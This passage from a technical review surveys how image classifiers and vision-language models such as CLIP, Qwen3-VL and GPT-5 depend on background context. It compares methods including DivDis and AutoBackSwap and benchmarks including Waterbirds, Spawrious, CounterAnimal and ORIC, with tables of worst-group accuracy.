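They prove that the features must then be linearly factored, so changing the animal and changing the context move them in orthogonal directions. This result supports the factorisation hypothesis of Ying and colleagues, whose experiments couldn't show that separate directions are necessary. But the proof depends on strict conditions, particularly the identical probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that a network given three cells will learn such features.

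### Unlabelled pictures of unusual combinations

Collecting pictures is often easier than labelling them. Lee and colleagues use unlabelled pictures in which the class doesn't follow the context. Their method, DivDis (from "diversify and disambiguate"), trains one network with two or more final layers, called heads:

1. On the labelled training pictures, every head learns to predict the label.
2. On the unlabelled pictures, a penalty makes the heads' predictions as independent of each other as possible.
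3. A person labels a few of the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

The penalty is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show equal numbers of bears and dogs, half of each on grass and half in water. If both heads predict from the context, they always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If one predicts from the animal and the other from the context, all four pairs of predictions are equally common, and the mutual information is 0.

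Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could use the context and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture, without either using the animal. The penalty discourages this solution because the heads' mutual information would still be 0.69. The penalty can't work on the training pictures alone, because there a head that follows the animal always agrees with one that follows the context.

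On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group with two heads and 16 extra labels. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8% when the researchers averaged the networks' predictions, and 36.0% when the researchers used extra labels to choose the better network. The labels alone therefore can't explain the gain, and they help only if one of the candidates has learned to use the bird. DivDis also scored over 75% at recognising the vehicle in two-part pictures that pair a digit with a car or truck, where the other methods did no better than guessing.

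In a harder test, each input combined four small images, all of which predicted the label. The network had four heads, and the best one for each part scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs of objects. Guessing would score 50%, and a network trained specifically on the photographs reached 68.7%. The heads learned several alternatives to the easiest cue, but barely learned the photographs, which were the cue most like an animal.

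DivDis also needs enough unlabelled pictures that show animals in the other class's context. Lee and colleagues used the Waterbirds validation set, which shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. If 95% of the unlabelled bears stood on grass and 95% of the dogs were in water, a head that classified by animal would agree with one that classified by context on 95% of the pictures. The penalty would then count against the pair of heads that the method is supposed to find.

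Averaging the predictions of several ordinary networks is simpler, but it adds no information. Hidayat found that it helped only when the context rule was moderately hard to learn. With eight photographs per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four photographs, it raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%, presumably because most of the networks had learned the same shortcut. With 32 or more, one network was already accurate. The gain at eight photographs disappeared with cross-entropy; one network and eight averaged networks both scored about 38%.

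### Marking where the animal is

If someone marks where the animal is, a developer can make counterexamples from the training pictures themselves. Roder and Schweighofer do this with a method called Automated Background Swapping, or AutoBackSwap:

1. **Detect.** A person divides a few hundred training pictures into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and marks the squares that contain the animal. A small network learns from these examples and marks the animal in the rest of the training set.
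2. **Infill.** The method cuts out the animal, and an image-generating network fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. **Recombine.** During training, the method rotates, resizes or moves a cut-out animal and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

If the original pictures contain only the six pairs of animal and context, a cut-out bear would appear on grass in a sixth of its new pictures and in each of the other five animals' contexts equally often. The new training set would contain all 36 combinations of animal and context in equal numbers, so the rule of predicting the animal from its context would no longer fit. The method needs no context labels when class and context are completely correlated, because the context can then be inferred from the class.

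The detector makes mistakes, so the method cuts out the animal twice. For the pasted animal, it keeps only squares where the detector finds the animal with high confidence, to avoid copying the old background. For the background, it removes every square that might contain the animal, because the infilling network could redraw the bird from a leftover wing.

On Waterbirds without counterexamples, AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 33.4% for standard training. One person had marked 287 pictures for it in just over four hours. The next best method, published by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg in 2021, reached 79.1% using exact outlines of every training bird. It adds pictures that keep the bird but replace its surroundings, and rewards the correct label on them. It also adds pictures with the bird removed, and penalises the original label on those.

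Waterbirds results may overstate how well AutoBackSwap works, because the test pictures, like the ones AutoBackSwap makes, show birds pasted onto backgrounds. The dogs in Spawrious and the vehicles that Roder and Schweighofer generated provide a separate check. For both, the detector was trained on 400 pictures marked by SAM 3, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

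| Test | Standard training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, Easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Dogs, one-to-one, Medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Dogs, one-to-one, Hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, Easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Dogs, many-to-many, Medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
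| Dogs, many-to-many, Hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Vehicles, many-to-many | 9.5% | 4.8% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

Group DRO helped in the one-to-one versions, where the shared background weakens the link between breed and setting, but did worse than standard training in the many-to-many versions. Swapping backgrounds helped most on the vehicles, where standard training had almost completely failed for the worst group. Errors remained on the hardest dog test, so swapping doesn't always solve the problem, even when the misleading cue is the background.

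Marking too little of the animal did much more harm than marking too much. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers marked only squares that the bird filled completely, but hardly changed when they marked every square it touched. The quality of the scenery mattered less, as filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

Swapping backgrounds can't remove a cue that is on the animal itself, as Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge. In the six-animal experiment, the birds come from dimly lit photographs. A bird cut out of one stays dark when pasted onto sunlit grass, so the rule "dark animals are birds" would still fit every training picture. Swapping should work better for the grass in the bear pictures or the rock in the sheep pictures, because these cues mostly surround the animal.

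*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses context labels instead of marks on the animal. It trains one network to name the class and another to name the context, and penalises overlap between heat maps of the regions each network uses. On the hardest many-to-many version of Spawrious, this raised worst-group accuracy from 54.9% with standard training to 66.3%. On Waterbirds, the best of its five versions scored 87.5%, against 86.0% for Group DRO. The paper screened 11 ways of comparing the maps before choosing these versions, so such a small lead may be due to chance.

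Context labels add less information when each class has only one context. In many-to-many Spawrious, the same dog breeds appear in both dirt and jungle, so a network that predicts the context has to use the background. The penalty then pushes the network that predicts the class towards the dog. With six animals in six contexts, the label "grass" marks the same images as the label "bear", so both networks would have the same task. The penalty could then separate their maps without making the class network use the animal.

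### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on the next easiest one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this on UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road. Independently, 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost when these cues became misleading.

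| Method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Networks trained with Group DRO using only background labels relied less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. When only object labels were used, they relied less on the object and more on the background. Roder and Schweighofer also tried general augmentations, including CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. CutMix made the networks less dependent on the object but nearly tripled the loss from a misleading background.

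Gradient starvation may explain this. Once a method stops the network from using the background, the errors that the background had helped correct come back, and the network may learn to correct them using the object before it learns to use the car.

Methods that infer the shortcut from a partly trained network can miss the second cue. When Just Train Twice trained its first network for one pass through the data, it lost 8.1 points to a misleading background and 13.3 to a misleading object. With two passes, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points. The first network relied mainly on the background after one pass and about equally on both cues after two, so it misclassified different pictures in each case.

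The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set carry a Chinese watermark, and adding one to the test pictures lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after standard training and by 36 after training with altered backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures and is weak evidence that the network trained with altered backgrounds relied more on the watermark.

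Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut on pictures with that cue altered. Another small classifier estimates which cue has changed in a new picture and sets the weight of each final layer accordingly. This worked well on UrbanCars, but a developer has to know every shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it. For the six animals, the list would have to include the dim light on the birds and the horses' carriages as well as the grass and water.

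## Do large pretrained models also depend on context?

Large pretrained models also make more errors when objects appear in unusual places. But they depend on context for a different reason than the six-animal network does, and some errors attributed to context in tests have other causes. The newest models tested date from the second half of 2025, so the results don't show how well models released in 2026 would do.

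### Common and rare combinations on the web

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions, and some later versions used billions. Training makes a picture's representation similar to its own caption's and less similar to other captions'. To classify a picture, a user supplies the class names and takes the one whose representation is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no training pictures for the task.

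In a collection of that size, some bears stand in water and some dogs on grass. Probably none of the 36 cells is blank, but some hold far more pictures than others. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this unevenness by counting words in captions. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words x and y is

PMI = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

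where p(x, y) is the share of captions that contain both. Suppose "bear" appears in 1% of captions, "grass" in 5% and both in 0.1%. If the words were independent, both would appear in only 0.05%, so the ratio is 2 and the PMI is log 2, or 0.69. In the six-animal grid, with equally common classes, each animal and its own context have a PMI of log 6, or 1.79. For every other pair it is minus infinity.

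In CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures, accuracy on generated pictures of paired concepts had a correlation of 0.97 with PMI, which measures how often two words appear together in captions, adjusted for how common each word is. Accuracy differed by 14% between the top and bottom 5% of PMI values. Because of PMI's adjustment, rare objects alone can't explain this gap. But captions often don't mention the scenery, so word counts are only a rough guide to backgrounds.

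CLIP's way of training doesn't seem to offer any special protection against depending on context. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analyse a simplified linear version of this training. The object signal has strength 1 and variance σ², and the context signal has strength at least (σ² + 2)/2, which is 1.5 when σ² = 1. They prove that if almost every training picture follows the correlation between object and context, the model gets at least about half of the pictures that break it wrong.

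This theorem assumes a nearly complete correlation, so it describes the six-animal grid better than it describes data from the web. But an experiment with a weaker correlation gave a similar result. The researchers trained CLIP further on nine classes of objects, each shown against its own background colour in 80% of the pictures. CLIP's own training objective made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the background colour.

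### Zero-shot results on birds and dogs

In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer reported zero-shot results for three models on Waterbirds and the Spawrious dogs. The first was a large version of CLIP, ViT-bigG/14, trained on two billion pictures. For the second, SAM 3, they gave the model each class name to outline and chose the class whose outline covered the largest area. They told the third, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which answers questions in words, to ignore the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

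| Test | CLIP | SAM 3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.5% (60.0%) | 38.0% (64.1%) | 70.6% (86.5%) |
| Dogs, one-to-one, Easy | 79.6% (93.4%) | 59.9% (79.6%) | 72.8% (87.5%) |
| Dogs, one-to-one, Medium | 90.3% (95.5%) | 51.4% (77.2%) | 85.7% (90.3%) |
| Dogs, one-to-one, Hard | 79.6% (91.9%) | 59.9% (79.3%) | 73.4% (86.8%) |
| Dogs, many-to-many, Easy | 92.4% (97.0%) | 59.7% (80.6%) | 85.7% (93.0%) |
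| Dogs, many-to-many, Medium | 87.2% (94.0%) | 51.2% (77.6%) | 81.8% (89.5%) |
| Dogs, many-to-many, Hard | 79.9% (92.8%) | 64.0% (81.6%) | 73.8% (88.9%) |

CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't show that it relied on the background, even though it is close to the 33.4% of the ResNet-50 trained without counterexamples. A program that ignored the pictures and answered "landbird" at random 68% of the time would get about 68% of the landbirds and 32% of the waterbirds right, on either background. Since the test set has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, its average accuracy would be 60%, so it would match both CLIP's average and its worst-group accuracy. Heavy reliance on the background could also produce these figures. The accuracies of all four groups would help separate the two explanations, but Roder and Schweighofer give only the lowest.

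*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports accuracy for all four combinations of bird and background, using an earlier CLIP model from OpenAI. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The wrong background lowered accuracy by 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds. Context clearly had an effect, but the worst group's accuracy was still more than twice as high as in the newer test.

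The class names may account for part of the difference, if the two tests worded them differently. Few captions are likely to call a robin a "landbird", and the word "waterbird" contains the name of the misleading background. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which CLIP models confused an ImageNet class with something else. Some involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" or words with two meanings such as "crane". The models were more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous names. A researcher could check the effect on Waterbirds by giving CLIP the species names and sorting its predictions into the two classes.

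Pasting and the mislabelled species affect birds on both backgrounds, so they can lower the scores but are less likely to cause a gap between backgrounds.

CLIP did much better on the dogs in Spawrious than on the birds in Waterbirds. In three of the six versions of Spawrious, it had a higher worst-group accuracy than every method trained on the dataset. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that pretraining data contain many dogs and no strong link between these breeds and backgrounds. The breed names are also ordinary words. The birds and dogs differ in all these ways, so comparing the two datasets can't show which difference matters most.

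SAM 3's scores are weak evidence about whether it depends on context. The model could outline the same bird for both "landbird" and "waterbird", which would make the comparison of outlined areas almost arbitrary. It also did worse than CLIP on the dogs, where the class names are clear.

The evidence for Qwen3-VL is more direct. Roder and Schweighofer report that its accuracy dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background, although they don't say by how much. Removing that instruction should make no difference to a model that doesn't use the background.

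The six animals would make a better zero-shot test than Waterbirds because "bear" and "dog" are ordinary class names and NICO++ has real photographs of all 36 combinations. But those photographs came from web searches, so a pretrained model may have trained on some of them.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to compare CLIP's accuracy on real photographs of the same animals in different places. They collected photographs from the wildlife observation site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the rest by hand with one of 14 backgrounds. They then ran a small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as options.

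For each animal, the pictures on the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those on the background with the lowest became the hard group. Keeping only animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures.

Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common but plausible. However, they chose the backgrounds by accuracy, not by how often each occurs. Some pairs fit the description well, such as polar bears on snow (97.6% correct) and on grass (70.9%). Others fit less well. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees, which are not an unusual place for a vulture. A perched vulture also looks different from one in flight.

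The table shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate on hard pictures divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Fall in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
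| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. More training data made little difference. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B only reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 from 17.6 to 16.0 points. Better-filtered data helped more. DataComp-1B has about half as many images as LAION-2B, but the drop with it was only 9.4 points.

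The smaller falls in accuracy may reflect better recognition in general rather than less use of the background. Larger models and better data reduced errors on easy and hard pictures by about the same proportion, so the hard pictures still caused almost twice as many errors. However, Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure that adjusts for accuracy on the easy pictures, and report that their conclusions held.

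Two early models that answer in words, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, lost 8 and 10 points when they had to choose among 20 similar names. But they recognised fewer than half the animals even in the easy pictures, so their smaller drops don't show that they depend less on context.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these shortcuts, but how they chose the pictures makes this comparison hard to interpret. They chose backgrounds by one CLIP model's errors, which guarantees that this model does worse on the hard group, partly by chance. Other CLIP models of the same design lost 22 to 24 points instead of 30, but they probably share some of the first model's errors because they also learned from captioned web pictures.

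The researchers acknowledge the bias, which they intended because they wanted to find shortcuts that CLIP learns. They also point out that earlier tests used pictures chosen for the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which may have made CLIP look better. CounterAnimal therefore can't show which kind of model depends more on context in general.

### How much of the fall comes from the background?

If the background causes the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal, isolating the animal should close it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that for some CLIP models, isolating the animal hardly changed the gap, which stayed at about 10% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and 6% for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. Background alone can't explain these gaps, but the animal's lighting, which also counts as context, may still differ between the groups.

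Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at which part of each picture led CLIP to its wrong answer. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the model from using one group at a time, and measures how much the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside the object.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard ones. That is 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Most of the errors (60.4%) confused similar kinds of animal, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

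This is good evidence that CounterAnimal overstates the role of the background, but the method may understate that role. It shows which regions make a picture similar to the wrong label, not which regions changed the answer from one label to another. If a jaguar's coat fits "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, a grassy background could decide between them, but the map would still highlight the coat. Context used as a tie-breaker would have its greatest effect on such confusions between similar-looking animals.

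Agarwal and colleagues also made a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing program to place each object in 20 backgrounds. The ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points from its accuracy on the original pictures, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to over 50 points for others. In this test, the background accounted for 15.6% of errors. Editing flaws could explain part of the fall, although human raters gave the edits 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the objects, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026).

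Making the object smaller increased reliance on the background much more consistently. Across 18 CLIP-type models, the background accounted for 14% to 36% of errors at the original size and 28% to 51% with smaller objects. The most accurate model, a ViT-H/14, scored 65.2% at the original size and 39.3% with smaller objects, and the share of its errors due to the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. Pretraining on billions of pictures has not removed the effect found earlier in a ResNet-18, which did better on Waterbirds when experimenters enlarged the bird.

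### Asking models about unexpected objects

Models that answer questions about images in words can miss objects that are unusual for a scene and report expected objects that aren't there. In an example from *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

Their benchmark consists of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. In 1,000 of them the object is present but unexpected, and in another 1,000 it is absent but plausible. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a picture and kept smaller objects that it rated unlikely to be there. To find plausible absent objects, they used CLIP to score how well each name fitted a similar picture.

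GPT-5 answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct answered 79.6%. GPT-5 detected 70.9% of the unexpected objects and rejected about 87% of the plausible but absent ones. Qwen3-VL detected 74.6% and rejected 84.7%. Both models missed unexpected objects more often than they reported absent ones.

In a pilot test with 50 questions, the researchers kept the pictures and correct answers the same but asked about different objects. They replaced 25 objects that were present with others in the picture that suited the scene less well, and 25 that were absent with other absent objects that were more plausible there. The accuracy of four models fell from 96–100% to 56–60%. The researchers argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the pictures were identical. But the test doesn't rule it out, because the new objects that were present may also have been smaller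 or harder to see.

Comparing objects of similar size is more convincing. Among large objects, GPT-5 found 94.3% in an older benchmark with more typical questions and 84.3% in ORIC. Among small objects, it found 78.2% in the older benchmark and 67.9% in ORIC. Size matters, but it doesn't explain the roughly 10-point difference between benchmarks within each size group. Selection may explain some of it, since GPT-5 helped choose the unexpected objects and could be especially likely to miss those it had rated implausible.

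*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of misleading cues. The researchers started with 11,225 wrong answers that GPT-4o had given to questions about pictures. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as taking a person near a lake to be wet. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

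| Model | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

These scores show that such cues could still mislead strong models of early 2025. They don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers selected the 124 cases from a pool of 55,911 questions on the basis that models failed on them. Background is also only one of six categories of cue. Objects that usually appear together and objects that dominate the picture make up 70% of the cases.

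Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it to 48.4%. Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures containing some of the cues and tested it on original pictures containing other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, although each test had only about 25 original pictures. Its overall performance fell by 14%, which suggests that it had also been using such cues to answer ordinary questions correctly.
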